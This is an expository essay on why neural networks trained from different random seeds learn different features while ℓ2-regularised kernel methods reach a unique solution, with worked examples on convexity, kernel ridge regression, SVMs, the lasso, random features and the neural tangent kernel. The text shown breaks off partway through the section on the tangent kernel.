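# Why neural networks trained from different random seeds learn different features, while kernel methods with ℓ2 regularisation reach one solution

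## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Neural network training usually starts with random values for the weights, the network's adjustable parameters, and changes them in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A second run on the same examples from different starting values usually produces a network that scores about as well but has learned different features of the input and makes some different mistakes. Kernel methods instead combine features fixed before training. With ℓ2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, their training problem has exactly one best solution, so every run that solves the problem reaches it.

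In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020, published at ICLR in 2023), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li study why the average of several networks, identical except for their random seeds, performs better than each network alone. They prove that, for one kind of data, the random initial weights decide which features a network learns. By contrast, they write, a kernel method with an ℓ2 penalty has a unique global minimum, so the choice of optimisation algorithm makes no difference and "the random seed of the initialization does not matter".

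The second statement rests on a symmetry between features. Earlier work studied data with two unequal features, one that helps a network memorise its examples and one that carries over to new inputs. With such data, the learning rate (the size of the training steps) determines which one the network learns. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each class two equivalent features. Nothing in the data or the algorithm favours either, so the starting weights determine which one the network learns.

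### How a model trains

A model, in this setting, is a function f(w, x) that takes an input x, say the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, say a score for each possible label. The w stands for the weights. A neural network with one hidden layer and a single output has the form

f(x) = a₁σ(b₁·x) + a₂σ(b₂·x) + … + aₘσ(bₘ·x).

Here the weights are the numbers aⱼ and the vectors bⱼ, the dot is an inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries), and σ is a nonlinear function such as max(0, z). Each of the m terms contains one hidden unit. Deeper networks feed the outputs of one such layer into the next.

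The training loss L(w) is a number that measures how badly a model with weights w fits the training examples, for instance the average squared difference between its outputs and the right answers. Because the examples are fixed, the loss depends only on the weights. It can be pictured as a landscape where each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is the height there. ℓ2 regularisation adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to that height, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is a positive number that the user chooses. If two settings fit the examples equally well, the one with the smaller ‖w‖² is then lower. In neural networks, this penalty is usually called weight decay.

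Gradient descent is the standard way of getting to low ground. The gradient ∇L(w) lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight grows. The algorithm moves every weight a short distance the other way,

w ← w − η∇L(w),

and repeats, with η as the learning rate. Most neural-network training uses a stochastic variant, which estimates the gradient at each step from a small batch of examples and so needs an order in which to go through them.

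Training also needs initial weights. A linear model can start with every weight at zero, but the network above cannot usefully start with identical hidden units. Units with equal weights receive equal gradients, so they stay equal at every step and act as one unit repeated m times. Random initial weights make the units different, which is why training a network involves a seed.

A random seed is the number that starts the deterministic procedure a computer uses to generate random numbers. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a neural network library, resetting the seed to the same value makes a random operation return identical results. In a training run, the seed typically controls more than the initial weights. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) lists the usual sources of randomness, including the initialisation, the order of the batches, random changes to the training data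 such as cropping an image, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Low-level library operations add some variation that fixing the seed does not necessarily remove. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, the network trains by plain gradient descent from random Gaussian weights, so two runs on the same examples differ only in their initialisation.

### Features and kernels

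A feature is a function of the input that a model combines with others to make its prediction. In the one-hidden-layer network, the features are the functions σ(bⱼ·x), and the weights aⱼ combine them. Training adjusts the bⱼ as well as the aⱼ, so the features themselves change, which is called feature learning. On photographs of cars, one unit might come to respond to wheels and another to headlights, though no one specified either feature in advance.

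A kernel method leaves the features alone. Somebody picks a feature map Φ, which turns each input x into a list of feature values Φ(x), and training only finds the weights w in f(x) = w·Φ(x). The name comes from a shortcut. As Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, define it, a kernel is a function k that measures how similar two inputs are and equals the inner product of their feature vectors:

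k(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′).

An input with two entries, x = (x₁, x₂), can be mapped to the three features x₁², √2·x₁x₂ and x₂². The inner product of two such feature vectors is (x·x′)², so a program can compute this similarity by squaring x·x′, without computing the features. This saves little computation here, but the Gaussian kernel, which decreases with the squared distance between inputs, has infinitely many features, so the shortcut is necessary.

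A kernel method's prediction is a weighted sum over the training examples, f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ), in which examples similar to the new input count for more. Hofmann and colleagues introduce the idea with a classifier that averages the feature vectors of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the nearer average. This classifier has no training run, so it has no starting point that could influence the result. More capable kernel methods minimise a loss, but the loss landscape stays simple because the model is linear in its weights, however nonlinear the features are.

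### Convex and non-convex losses

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. A minimum is local if no nearby point is lower, and global if no point anywhere is lower. Every local minimum of a convex function is also global, so descent cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is higher than the global one.

Most neural-network losses are not convex. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Beyond Gradient Descent* compares minimising such a loss to looking for the lowest point in the United States while seeing only the immediate surroundings. Walking downhill leads into a valley, but the walker can't tell from there whether a lower one lies beyond the hills. The function x·cos(πx), plotted in Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning*, shows the same problem in one dimension. Between −1 and 2, it has a shallow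 local minimum near −0.3 and its global minimum near 1.1, separated by a hump at about 0.3. Gradient descent with small steps ends in the shallow valley if it starts left of the hump and in the deep one if it starts right of it.

Convexity alone does not make the starting point irrelevant. The function max(|x| − 1, 0), an example in Dive into Deep Learning's *Convexity*, is convex, but its floor is flat from −1 to 1 and every point on the floor is a global minimum. A descent that starts outside the floor stops at the edge nearest its start. Adding the ℓ2 penalty, (λ/2)x², curves the floor up on both sides and leaves a single lowest point, at 0. The penalty makes the function strictly convex, meaning that the line between any two points of its graph lies strictly above the graph in between, and a strictly convex function has at most one minimum. The uniqueness proof for kernel methods relies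 mainly on this fact.

A non-convex loss can also have many equally good minima, and for neural networks this is at least as important as the existence of worse local minima. A simple example has two weights. Let the model be f(x) = a·b·x, with one training example whose input and target are both 1, so the loss is (ab − 1)². Every pair with ab = 1 has zero loss, including (1, 1), (½, 2) and (−1, −1), and these pairs form two separate curves. The loss is not convex, because it is 1 at (0, 0), halfway between the zero-loss solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Gradient descent goes to (1, 1) if it starts at (0.5, 0.5), and to (−1, −1) if it starts at (−0.5, −0.5).

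Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived the full set of global minima for the general version of this model, a two-layer linear network with output W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. If the hidden layer is not too narrow, every local minimum is global, but the global minima still form a high-dimensional set. This is because replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged.

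### Three meanings of "different solution"

Two trained models can differ in their weights, in their internal features, or in their predictions. In the two-weight model, the runs that ended at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have different weights but make the same predictions. Much confusion about seeds comes from not specifying which kind of difference is meant.

Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function with the same features. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but only reorders the features. With d hidden units there are d! such orderings (1 × 2 × … × d), so even a modest network has an enormous number of equivalent versions. Two seeds almost never lead to the same weights, but that alone doesn't show that the networks work differently.

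Two networks learn different features when their hidden units compute different functions of the input, though their predictions may still agree. In the two-weight model the feature is b·x, which is x in one solution and −x in the other, and the outer weight cancels the sign change. Braun and colleagues took a task that links items to their positions in a hierarchy and chose optimal weights under which the hidden-layer representations of the items form the shape of an elephant, which has nothing to do with the hierarchy. The outputs were still correct. Anyone who compares features therefore has to decide first which changes to ignore. Reordering the units is an obvious change to ignore, but rotating the whole hidden layer, or flipping a sign as in the two-weight model, is more debatable. Two networks can count as alike under one rule and as different under a stricter one.

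Two models make different predictions when they give different outputs on the same input. Networks that fit the same training examples perfectly agree on those examples but may disagree on any other input. Equal accuracy doesn't show that two models agree, because two classifiers that each get one image in ten wrong can be wrong about the same images or about entirely separate ones.

Two networks with the same architecture but different predictions must have different weights, because the weights determine the function. They need not have different features, since the last layer can combine the same features in different proportions. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) states that if two networks' outputs differ and the final layer cannot account for the whole difference, then their internal activations differ at some layer. Networks with different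 activations can still produce the same outputs, as the elephant example shows.

An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained models, gives a practical test of the third kind of difference. If all the members make identical predictions, the average is identical to each of them and nothing improves, which is why Allen-Zhu and Li add that an ensemble of such kernel methods "does not help at all". If the average gets more inputs right than its members do, the members must disagree on some inputs. In the plain-language account that Microsoft Research published in 2021, Allen-Zhu and Li draw this conclusion for networks trained from different seeds, which have nearly the same test scores but compute different functions. They also attribute the disagreement to different features, which a gain from averaging cannot establish alone.

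### The conditions on each half

For a kernel method with one minimum, the three senses coincide because the features are the same by construction, and the same weights on the same features give the same predictions. But Allen-Zhu and Li's brief remark assumes several conditions. The loss must be convex and the penalty must have a positive coefficient. The optimiser must reach the minimum, since a run that stops early can still depend on where it began. Every run must also use the same features, which fails if the program draws them at random.

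The theorem about networks covers only a two-layer convolutional network (a type common in image recognition) trained on multi-view data, in which most examples of a class carry several features and any one of them is enough to classify the example. In this setting, the seed changes which features a network learns, and therefore its predictions on examples that lack the learned features. Experiments are needed to show whether photographs and larger networks fit this description. A non-convex loss and a random start are not enough to produce this effect. The model a·b·x has both, but every run that brings its loss to zero makes the same predictions.

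## Why a kernel method with ℓ2 regularisation has one solution

The unique minimum that Allen-Zhu and Li mention has a short proof, and each of its assumptions does a separate job.

The setting is a kernel k with its feature map Φ, and n training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). The candidates are all functions of the form f(x) = w·Φ(x). The norm ‖f‖ is the length of the weight vector w that produces f, or of the shortest such vector if there are several. Training looks for the candidate that minimises

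J(f) = ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) + λ‖f‖²,

where ℓ measures the error on one example and λ is positive. Some texts write λ/2 or divide the losses by n, which only changes the scale of λ.

The loss ℓ has to be convex in the prediction. Squared error is convex, and so are the logistic and hinge losses commonly used for classification. Since the prediction w·Φ(x) is linear in the weights w, the total loss is then convex in w too.

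### An example with one data point

With one training example, x = (1, 1) and y = 2, and the two entries of x as features, the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has squared loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Every pair of weights that sums to 2 fits the example perfectly, so the minimisers of the loss form a straight line rather than a single point.

Without a penalty, the slope of the loss is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 2) for both weights. Each step of gradient descent therefore moves w₁ and w₂ by the same amount, so w₁ − w₂ stays constant. A run from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and a run from (3, 0) ends at (2.5, −0.5). Both predict 2 on the training example, but on the new input (1, 0) the first predicts 1 and the second 2.5.

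Now add the penalty with λ = 0.1, which is 0.1(w₁² + w₂²). At a minimum both slopes are zero:

2(w₁ + w₂ − 2) + 0.2w₁ = 0 and 2(w₁ + w₂ − 2) + 0.2w₂ = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives w₁ = w₂, and substituting back gives 2/2.1 ≈ 0.952 for both weights. Both runs now reach this solution and predict 0.952 at (1, 0). The regularisation makes the fit slightly worse, lowering the prediction on the training example from 2 to about 1.905.

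### Why two different functions cannot both be best

Suppose two different functions, f and g, both reach the lowest possible value of J, which we call m. Let h = (f + g)/2 be their average.

Because the loss is convex, the loss of h is at most the average of the losses of f and g. The penalty does better than that. Expanding the squares gives the identity

‖h‖² = ½‖f‖² + ½‖g‖² − ¼‖f − g‖².

With plain numbers, 1 and 3 have the average 2, whose square is 4, while the average of their squares is 5. The missing 1 is a quarter of the squared difference. Adding the loss and the penalty gives

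J(h) ≤ m − (λ/4)‖f − g‖².

Since f and g differ, the last term is positive, so h has a value below m. But m is the lowest possible value, so f and g cannot both reach it.

The argument needs both a convex loss and a positive λ. With λ = 0 the subtracted term vanishes, which is why the one-point example can have a whole line of solutions. If the loss is not convex, there can be more than one solution even when λ is positive. For example, with a single weight w, a single input x = 1, the loss (w² − 1)² and the penalty 0.1w², the objective has two equally low minima, at w ≈ 0.975 and w ≈ −0.975, and the sign of the starting weight determines which one gradient descent finds.

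Strict convexity rules out two minimisers but does not guarantee that one exists. As Tibshirani points out in the work on ℓ1 penalties discussed further on, the function e⁻ᵘ is strictly convex but never attains a lowest value, because it keeps falling towards zero. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a convex function has no minimiser, one, or infinitely many, whereas a strongly convex one has exactly one. A strongly convex function is at least as curved everywhere as some fixed bowl (μ/2)‖w‖² with μ > 0. Adding the penalty λ‖w‖² to a convex loss makes the objective strongly convex, with μ = 2λ. The penalty helps ensure that a minimiser exists by ruling out weights far from zero. The zero function has objective value J(0), so if the loss is never negative, no function with λ‖f‖² above J(0) can be the minimiser. In the one-point example J(0) = 4, so the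 minimiser must satisfy w₁² + w₂² ≤ 40. *Deep kernel hedging* (2026) proves existence and uniqueness together for any continuous convex loss that is bounded from below, including for kernels with infinitely many features.

The averaging argument also limits how far a nearly optimal function can be from the best one. If f* is the best function and f is any other, J(f) exceeds J(f*) by at least (λ/2)‖f − f*‖². This limit loosens as λ shrinks, so when λ is tiny, two functions can have almost the same value of J and still be far apart.

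### The representer theorem

The Gaussian kernel's weight vector has infinitely many entries, so no computer can store it. The representer theorem removes the difficulty. It guarantees that the best function has the form

f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ),

with one number αᵢ for each training example. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes this as a kind of dimensionality reduction, because the number of unknowns now depends on the number of examples and not on the number of features.

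The proof splits the weight vector into w = u + v, where u is a combination of the training examples' feature vectors Φ(x₁), …, Φ(xₙ) and v is perpendicular to all of them. The prediction on a training example is w·Φ(xᵢ) = u·Φ(xᵢ) + v·Φ(xᵢ), and the last term is zero, so v does not affect the loss. It does affect the penalty, because ‖w‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² by Pythagoras's theorem. Removing a nonzero v therefore lowers the penalty without changing the loss. The best w must have v = 0, so it is a combination of the Φ(xᵢ), which is the form above.

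In the one-point example, u is the part of w along (1, 1) and v is the part along (1, −1). The starting point (3, 0) splits into u = (1.5, 1.5) and v = (1.5, −1.5). Unpenalised gradient descent moves u to (1, 1) but leaves v unchanged, because v does not affect the prediction on the training point. The run ends at (2.5, −0.5), keeping only v from its starting point. The run from (0, 0) starts and ends with v = 0. The same holds for any unpenalised linear model trained by gradient descent with a loss that depends only on the predictions. The gradient is a combination of the training features Φ(xᵢ), so training does not change the part of the initial weights perpendicular to them. That part can change the predictions on new inputs whose features are not a combination of the training ones, and the penalty is the only term in the objective that acts on it.

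The representer theorem does not require a convex loss, so it does not by itself prove that the solution is unique. With a non-convex loss, several functions may minimise the regularised objective, each a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the training examples.

### The formula for squared loss

For squared loss the coefficients have an exact formula. Let K be the n × n kernel matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is k(xᵢ, xⱼ), and let y be the list of targets. A function with coefficients α has the predictions Kα on the training examples and the squared norm αᵀKα. The objective becomes

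J(α) = ‖y − Kα‖² + λαᵀKα.

Its gradient is 2K((K + λI)α − y), where I is the identity matrix, and this is zero for

α = (K + λI)⁻¹y.

Kernel ridge regression has one solution because the matrix it inverts, the kernel matrix plus λI, always has an inverse. A kernel matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and adding λI with λ > 0 raises every eigenvalue by λ, so none of them is zero.

The formula depends only on the kernel, the data and λ, so the initial weights, learning rate and seed don't affect the solution. In the one-point example, K = (1, 1)·(1, 1) = 2, so α = 2/(2 + 0.1) ≈ 0.952 and f(x) = 0.952(x₁ + x₂), the same solution as before. As λ shrinks towards zero, α approaches 1 and the weights approach (1, 1), the shortest weight vector that fits the example exactly.

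The function is unique, but its coefficients α may not be. If two training inputs are identical, only the sum of their coefficients matters, and a solver that minimises J(α) directly may split that sum in any way. More generally, two optimal coefficient vectors can differ by a vector that K sends to zero, which doesn't change the function. Two runs could therefore give different α but identical predictions.

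### Support vector machines and the offset

The support vector machine (SVM) is a kernel classifier for two classes, labelled +1 and −1. It predicts the class from the sign of the score w·Φ(x) + b, where the offset b shifts the boundary between the classes. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·Φ(x) + b)), is zero when the score has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 1, and it increases linearly otherwise. The usual SVM leaves b out of the penalty.

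The uniqueness result has a gap because the penalty omits b. Burges and Crisp, in *Uniqueness of the SVM Solution*, worked out exactly when this gap matters. They write the objective as ½‖w‖² + C times the sum of the hinge losses, so a large C corresponds to a small λ (C = 1/(2λ)). The averaging argument still applies to w, so all solutions share the same w. It doesn't show that b is unique, because the objective has no strictly convex term in b.

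Their example has two training points on a line, x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1. For C of ½ or more, the solution is unique, with w = 1 and b = 0. For C below ½, the weight is w = 2C, and every b from −1 + 2C to 1 − 2C is optimal. At C = ¼, w = ½ and b can lie anywhere between −½ and ½, so the class boundary can lie anywhere between the two training points. An input at 0.5 gets the label +1 with b = ½ and the label −1 with b = −½. Between the limits on b, both points have a positive hinge loss, so raising b slightly lowers one loss by exactly as much as it raises the other.

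Burges and Crisp conclude that such ties are the exception. When every example has the same C, a tie requires equally many support vectors (the training examples with non-zero coefficients) in the two classes. Giving the two points in the example different values of C breaks the tie, and so does raising the hinge loss to a power greater than 1, which makes the whole solution unique. *Some Properties of Regularized Kernel Methods* (De Vito, Rosasco and colleagues, 2004) proves a version of the representer theorem that holds for arbitrary offset terms, in regression and classification, whether or not the loss is differentiable. So an SVM solver's starting point can change only the offset b, and only when there is a tie.

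### Why the optimiser does not matter

The uniqueness proof does not depend on the algorithm, so any method that reaches the minimum returns the same function, whether it solves the linear system for α directly or follows the gradient from a random start. With gradient descent, two runs from different starting points even get closer with every step.

Let w and v now be the weights of two runs on the same objective. The gradient of the penalty λ‖w‖² is 2λw, so after one step of size η the gap between the runs is

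w′ − v′ = (1 − 2ηλ)(w − v) − η(∇L(w) − ∇L(v)),

where L is the loss without the penalty. For squared loss, the difference of the two gradients is A(w − v), where A is a matrix that describes the curvature of L. Since L is convex, A has no negative eigenvalues, so the last term can only pull the runs closer, provided that η is small enough that the step does not overshoot. The gap therefore shrinks to at most 1 − 2ηλ times its previous length. *Shadowing Properties of Optimization Algorithms* (2019) proves the general version for smooth, strongly convex functions. Each step multiplies the gap by at most 1 − ημ, as long as η is no larger than one over the largest curvature, and the ℓ2 penalty gives μ = 2λ.

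With λ = η = 0.1, the factor is 0.98, so at most 0.98⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004 of the original gap remains after 500 steps. In the one-point example, the largest curvature is 4.2, so a step size of 0.1 is allowed. The data and the penalty both act on the part of the gap along (1, 1), and each step multiplies it by 0.58. Only the penalty acts on the part along (1, −1), so each step multiplies that part by 0.98. The runs from (0, 0) and (3, 0) start 3 apart and are less than 0.0001 apart after 500 steps.

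Without the penalty, the factor is only guaranteed not to exceed 1. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (2018) proves that a gradient step on a smooth convex function never moves two points further apart if η is below two divided by the largest curvature, but this doesn't guarantee that the points get closer. In the example, the unpenalised runs start 3 apart and settle at (1, 1) and (2.5, −0.5), about 2.12 apart. Both losses fall to zero, so either run's training curve would look like complete success.

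The same reasoning partly covers stochastic gradient descent. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) notes that if the loss on every batch is strongly convex, each batch's update is a contraction for a small enough learning rate. Two runs that use the same batches in the same order then converge towards each other wherever they started. If the batch orders differ, runs with a constant learning rate keep moving around near the common solution, because each batch pulls the weights towards its own minimum. They settle on the solution only if the learning rate decays suitably.

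The contraction argument needs a smooth loss, so it does not apply directly to the hinge loss, which has a kink. But w is unique even without smoothness, so any SVM solver that reaches the minimum finds the same w.

### What happens with an ℓ1 penalty

Not every penalty gives a unique solution. In the one-point example, we can replace λ(w₁² + w₂²) with the ℓ1 penalty λ(|w₁| + |w₂|) and keep λ = 0.1. For non-negative weights with sum s, the objective is (s − 2)² + 0.1s, which is lowest at s = 1.95. It depends only on s, so (1.95, 0), (0, 1.95) and every pair on the line segment between them are equally good. Weights of opposite signs do worse because their penalty is larger for the same sum. The predictions of the equally good solutions at (1, 0) range from 0 to 1.95.

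The solution again depends on the starting point. With very small steps, gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (0.975, 0.975), which uses both features equally, while from (3, 0) it ends at (1.95, 0), which ignores the second feature. The loss, the penalty and their sum are all convex, but the sum is not strictly convex. Between two non-negative solutions, |w₁| + |w₂| changes linearly, so the average of two optimal solutions is exactly as good as they are, and the contradiction used in the uniqueness proof does not arise.

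Linear regression with this penalty is called the lasso, and statisticians use it because it sets many weights to exactly zero and so picks out a small set of variables. Whether that set is well defined is therefore a practical matter. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, gives an example with five observations and ten variables, in which the fourth variable is the average of the second and third. Two standard algorithms, run on the same data with the same λ, returned different solutions:

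| Variable | First algorithm | Second algorithm | Range over all solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.893 | −0.893 | −0.893 only |
| 2 | 0.620 | 0.869 | 0.246 to 0.869 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.624 | 0 to 0.623 |
| 4 | 0.497 | 0 | 0 to 1.247 |

The second algorithm's 0.624 differs from the upper limit of 0.623 only by rounding. An analyst using the first algorithm would call the fourth variable relevant, but one using the second would not. The two models agree on an input exactly when its fourth entry is the average of its second and third, as it is throughout the training data.

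Tibshirani also proves that the lasso has either one solution or infinitely many, and that all solutions make the same predictions on the training inputs. The predictions agree because the squared loss is strictly convex in them, even when it is not strictly convex in the weights. The solutions also have the same total |w₁| + |w₂| + …, and no two give the same variable opposite signs. Without the penalty, when there are more variables than observations, some variable always has a positive weight in one least-squares solution and a negative weight in another.

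Several conditions make the lasso solution unique. The simplest is that no variable is a linear combination of the others across the training data, but this is impossible when the variables outnumber the observations. A weaker condition is that the columns of the data matrix are in general position. Roughly, this means that no column or its negative lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through a few of the others (counted with either sign), when that flat has fewer dimensions than there are observations. The one-point example violates this condition because both columns are the single number 1. Columns drawn from a continuous probability distribution satisfy it with probability one, however many variables there are. The lasso solution is then unique for squared loss and for any other differentiable, strictly convex loss, such as logistic loss. Non-unique solutions are therefore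 mainly a problem for discrete data, such as yes/no variables, or for data processed in a way that makes variables exactly dependent. General position is sufficient but not necessary. *On the Distribution, Model Selection Properties and Uniqueness of the Lasso Estimator* (2017) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the solution to be unique for every possible list of targets.

Even when the lasso solution is unique, a small change in the data can move it much further than the ridge solution. If the training input changes from (1, 1) to (1, 1.01), the columns differ and the unique lasso solution puts all the weight on the second feature. Changing each entry by about one per cent, to (1.01, 1), moves all the weight to the first feature. The ridge solution barely changes, from (0.952, 0.952) for (1, 1) to about (0.943, 0.953) for (1, 1.01).

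Adding a small squared penalty to the ℓ1 penalty, a combination known as the elastic net, makes the objective strictly convex again, so the solution is unique for every data set. As the weight on the squared penalty shrinks to zero, the elastic net solution converges, for almost every list of targets, to the lasso solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm. In the one-point example, that solution is (0.975, 0.975).

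### What uniqueness leaves open

The result holds for one fixed objective, and changing the kernel changes the objective and usually the solution. For example, if the second feature in the one-point example is doubled, so that Φ(x) = (x₁, 2x₂), the kernel value of the training example with itself is 5, and the formula gives α = 2/5.1 ≈ 0.392. The prediction at (1, 0) falls from 0.952 to 0.392, although the prediction at (1, 1) is still close to 2. The lemma in *Deep kernel hedging* holds for each fixed setting θ of the kernel's parameters, but searching over θ is a separate problem that need not be convex.

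The solution also depends on the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, each weight in the example is 2/3 instead of 0.952. Training on different data changes the solution too, even if the data are another random sample from the same source. Averaging models trained on different samples can help even when each is the unique best model for its sample.

If a run stops early, the contraction factor determines how much of the starting point's effect remains. With λ = η = 0.1, the run from (3, 0) has a difference w₁ − w₂ of about 1.09 after 50 steps and predicts 1.50 at (1, 0), while the run from (0, 0) predicts 0.95. Both predict 1.905 on the training example, so they have the same training loss even though they disagree at (1, 0). The starting point's effect fades more slowly with a weaker penalty. The gap along a direction the data do not constrain takes about 1/(2ηλ) steps to fall to 37 per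 cent of its size, which is 50 steps here and 5,000 steps when λ is 0.001.

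## How a random seed can still enter a kernel method

The uniqueness proof assumes that the kernel is fixed and that the model's output is exactly w·Φ(x). If a program draws its features at random, the kernel depends on the seed. A very wide neural network behaves like a kernel method that adds its fit to a random starting function, so its output contains a term besides w·Φ(x) that depends on the seed.

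### Random features

A kernel matrix has n² entries, so exact kernel methods become slow on large data sets. Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, proposed replacing the kernel's own features with a modest number of random ones and running ordinary ridge regression on them. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), each draw is a vector ω of standard Gaussian numbers, which gives two features, cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x). These contribute cos(ω·(x − x′)) to the inner product of x and x′, and the average of this cosine over all ω is exactly the Gaussian kernel. With m draws, the method approximates the kernel by the average of m cosines. On a census data set of 18,000 examples, 500 random features gave a test error of 5 per cent in 36 seconds, compared with 9 per cent in 13 minutes for an exact SVM.

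The drawn kernel typically differs from its expected value by an amount of order 1/√m, because it is an average of m independent terms. For two inputs at distance 1, the Gaussian kernel is about 0.607 and a single cosine has a standard deviation of about 0.447, so an average over 100 draws is typically off by about 0.045, and one over 10,000 draws by about 0.0045. Rahimi and Recht also show that, for a given pair of inputs, the probability of an error of ε or more is at most 2exp(−mε²/2), which is about 1.3 per cent for m = 1,000 and ε = 0.1.

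The same construction works with the hidden units of a neural network. In

f(x) = (1/√m)(a₁σ(b₁·x) + … + aₘσ(bₘ·x)),

the program draws the vectors bⱼ at random, freezes them and fits only the output weights aⱼ. The model is linear in the aⱼ, so the uniqueness proof covers it. But the seed chose the kernel, which is the average of σ(bⱼ·x)σ(bⱼ·x′) over the m units.

The seed's effect is easiest to see with a single unit. Take the earlier example with one training point, x = (1, 1) and y = 2, with λ = 0.1 and σ(z) = max(0, z). At the new input (1, 0), the best model predicts 1.818 if the draw is b = (1, 0) and 0 if the draw is b = (0, 1). Both models predict 1.818 at the training point, and each is the unique minimum of its own objective. Using the kernel averaged over Gaussian draws of b gives a prediction of about 0.971 at (1, 0), and models with more units approach that value whatever their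 seed.

### Averaging over many draws

Averaging the predictions of many random-feature models is not the same as averaging their kernels, because each prediction involves the inverse of that model's random kernel matrix. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, compared an infinite ensemble of such models with a single kernel regressor. All members train on the same n examples, from zero weights and without a penalty, but each draws its own m > n random features.

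Here x is a new input, X is the set of training inputs, k(x, X) is the list of kernel values between x and each training input, and K is the matrix of the average kernel. A feature's value at x is the sum of the best linear prediction from its values at the training inputs and a leftover that is uncorrelated with them. In every ensemble member, the predictable part contributes k(x, X)K⁻¹y, which is the kernel regressor's prediction. Only the leftover's contribution depends on the draw, and if it averages to zero, the infinite ensemble equals the kernel regressor.

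With Gaussian features, the leftover is independent of the training values, so its contribution averages to zero. Dern and colleagues state the equality for a much broader class of features, requiring only light tails and a feature matrix of full rank, but it cannot be exact for the whole class. Suppose there is one training input with target 1, and each random feature is equally likely to be 1 there and 0 at the new input, or 2 there and 1 at the new input. The average kernel predicts 0.4 at the new input. An infinite ensemble with two features per member predicts 0.325, and one with 100 features per member predicts about 0.399. The equality is thus a close approximation when m is large, which fits the experiment in which Dern and colleagues averaged 10,000 models on six data points and saw no difference from the kernel regressor. With a ridge penalty, the ensemble and kernel predictions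 differ even for Gaussian features, but the difference shrinks to zero with λ.

Dern and colleagues also calculate how much predictions vary between members. For Gaussian features, the variance of the prediction at a given input is proportional to 1/(m − n − 1), where m is the number of features and n the number of examples. The seed therefore matters most when there are only slightly more features than examples. With 1,000 examples, increasing the number of features from 1,101 to 2,001 reduces the variance by a factor of ten.

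### From a neural network to its tangent kernel

In an ordinary network the hidden weights train too, and the model is no longer linear in its weights. It is still nearly linear close to where it starts. Let θ stand for all the weights, θ₀ for their initial values and f₀ for the function that the untrained network computes. The first-order expansion around θ₀ is

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f₀(x) lists the derivatives of the output at x with respect to every weight, taken at θ₀. The right-hand side is a linear model in the displacement θ − θ₀, and its features are the entries of ∇f₀(x). Their inner product, ∇f₀(x)·∇f₀(x′), is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced.

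For the one-hidden-layer network above, the derivative with respect to aⱼ is σ(bⱼ·x)/√m, and the derivative with respect to bⱼ is aⱼσ′(bⱼ·x)x/√m. The NTK is therefore the average over the m units of

σ(bⱼ·x)σ(bⱼ·x′) + aⱼ²σ′(bⱼ·x)σ′(bⱼ·x′)(x·x′).

The first term is the random-feature kernel, and the second comes from training the hidden weights. Because the aⱼ and bⱼ are random, the NTK of a finite network depends on the seed. But it is an average over units, so by the law of large numbers it converges to a fixed kernel as the width m grows. Jacot and colleagues proved this for networks of any depth. The limit depends on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, but not on the seed.

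The expansion is useful only if the weights stay close to θ₀, and in wide networks with this scaling they do. The output changes at a rate of order 1/√m with each unit's weights. If all m units move by about 1/√m, the output changes by m × (1/√m) × (1/√m), which is of order 1. The network can therefore fit its targets while each weight moves a distance that shrinks toward zero as m grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains how proofs guarantee that the weights stay close to θ₀. While the kernel stays well-conditioned, the loss falls quickly, which limits how far the weights travel and so keeps the kernel near its initial value.

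Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, measured how much the weights and the kernel changed in networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 images of handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. As the width m grew, the relative change in the input and output weights fell as 1/√m, and the change in the kernel fell closer to 1/m. Jacot and colleagues compared the kernels from ten initialisations at each of two widths, 500 and 10,000. The kernels of the wider networks varied less between initialisations and stayed almost fixed over 200 steps, while those of the narrower networks grew noticeably.

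A model trains in the lazy regime when it stays close to its linear expansion. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that scale causes this, rather than width as such. If a model's output starts at zero and is multiplied by a factor α, the weights need to move only about 1/α to fit the targets, so a large α makes almost any smooth model lazy.

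### The starting function survives training

For squared loss, with no penalty and training to convergence, the infinitely wide network has a formula:

f(x) = k(x, X)K⁻¹y + f₀(x) − k(x, X)K⁻¹f₀(X).

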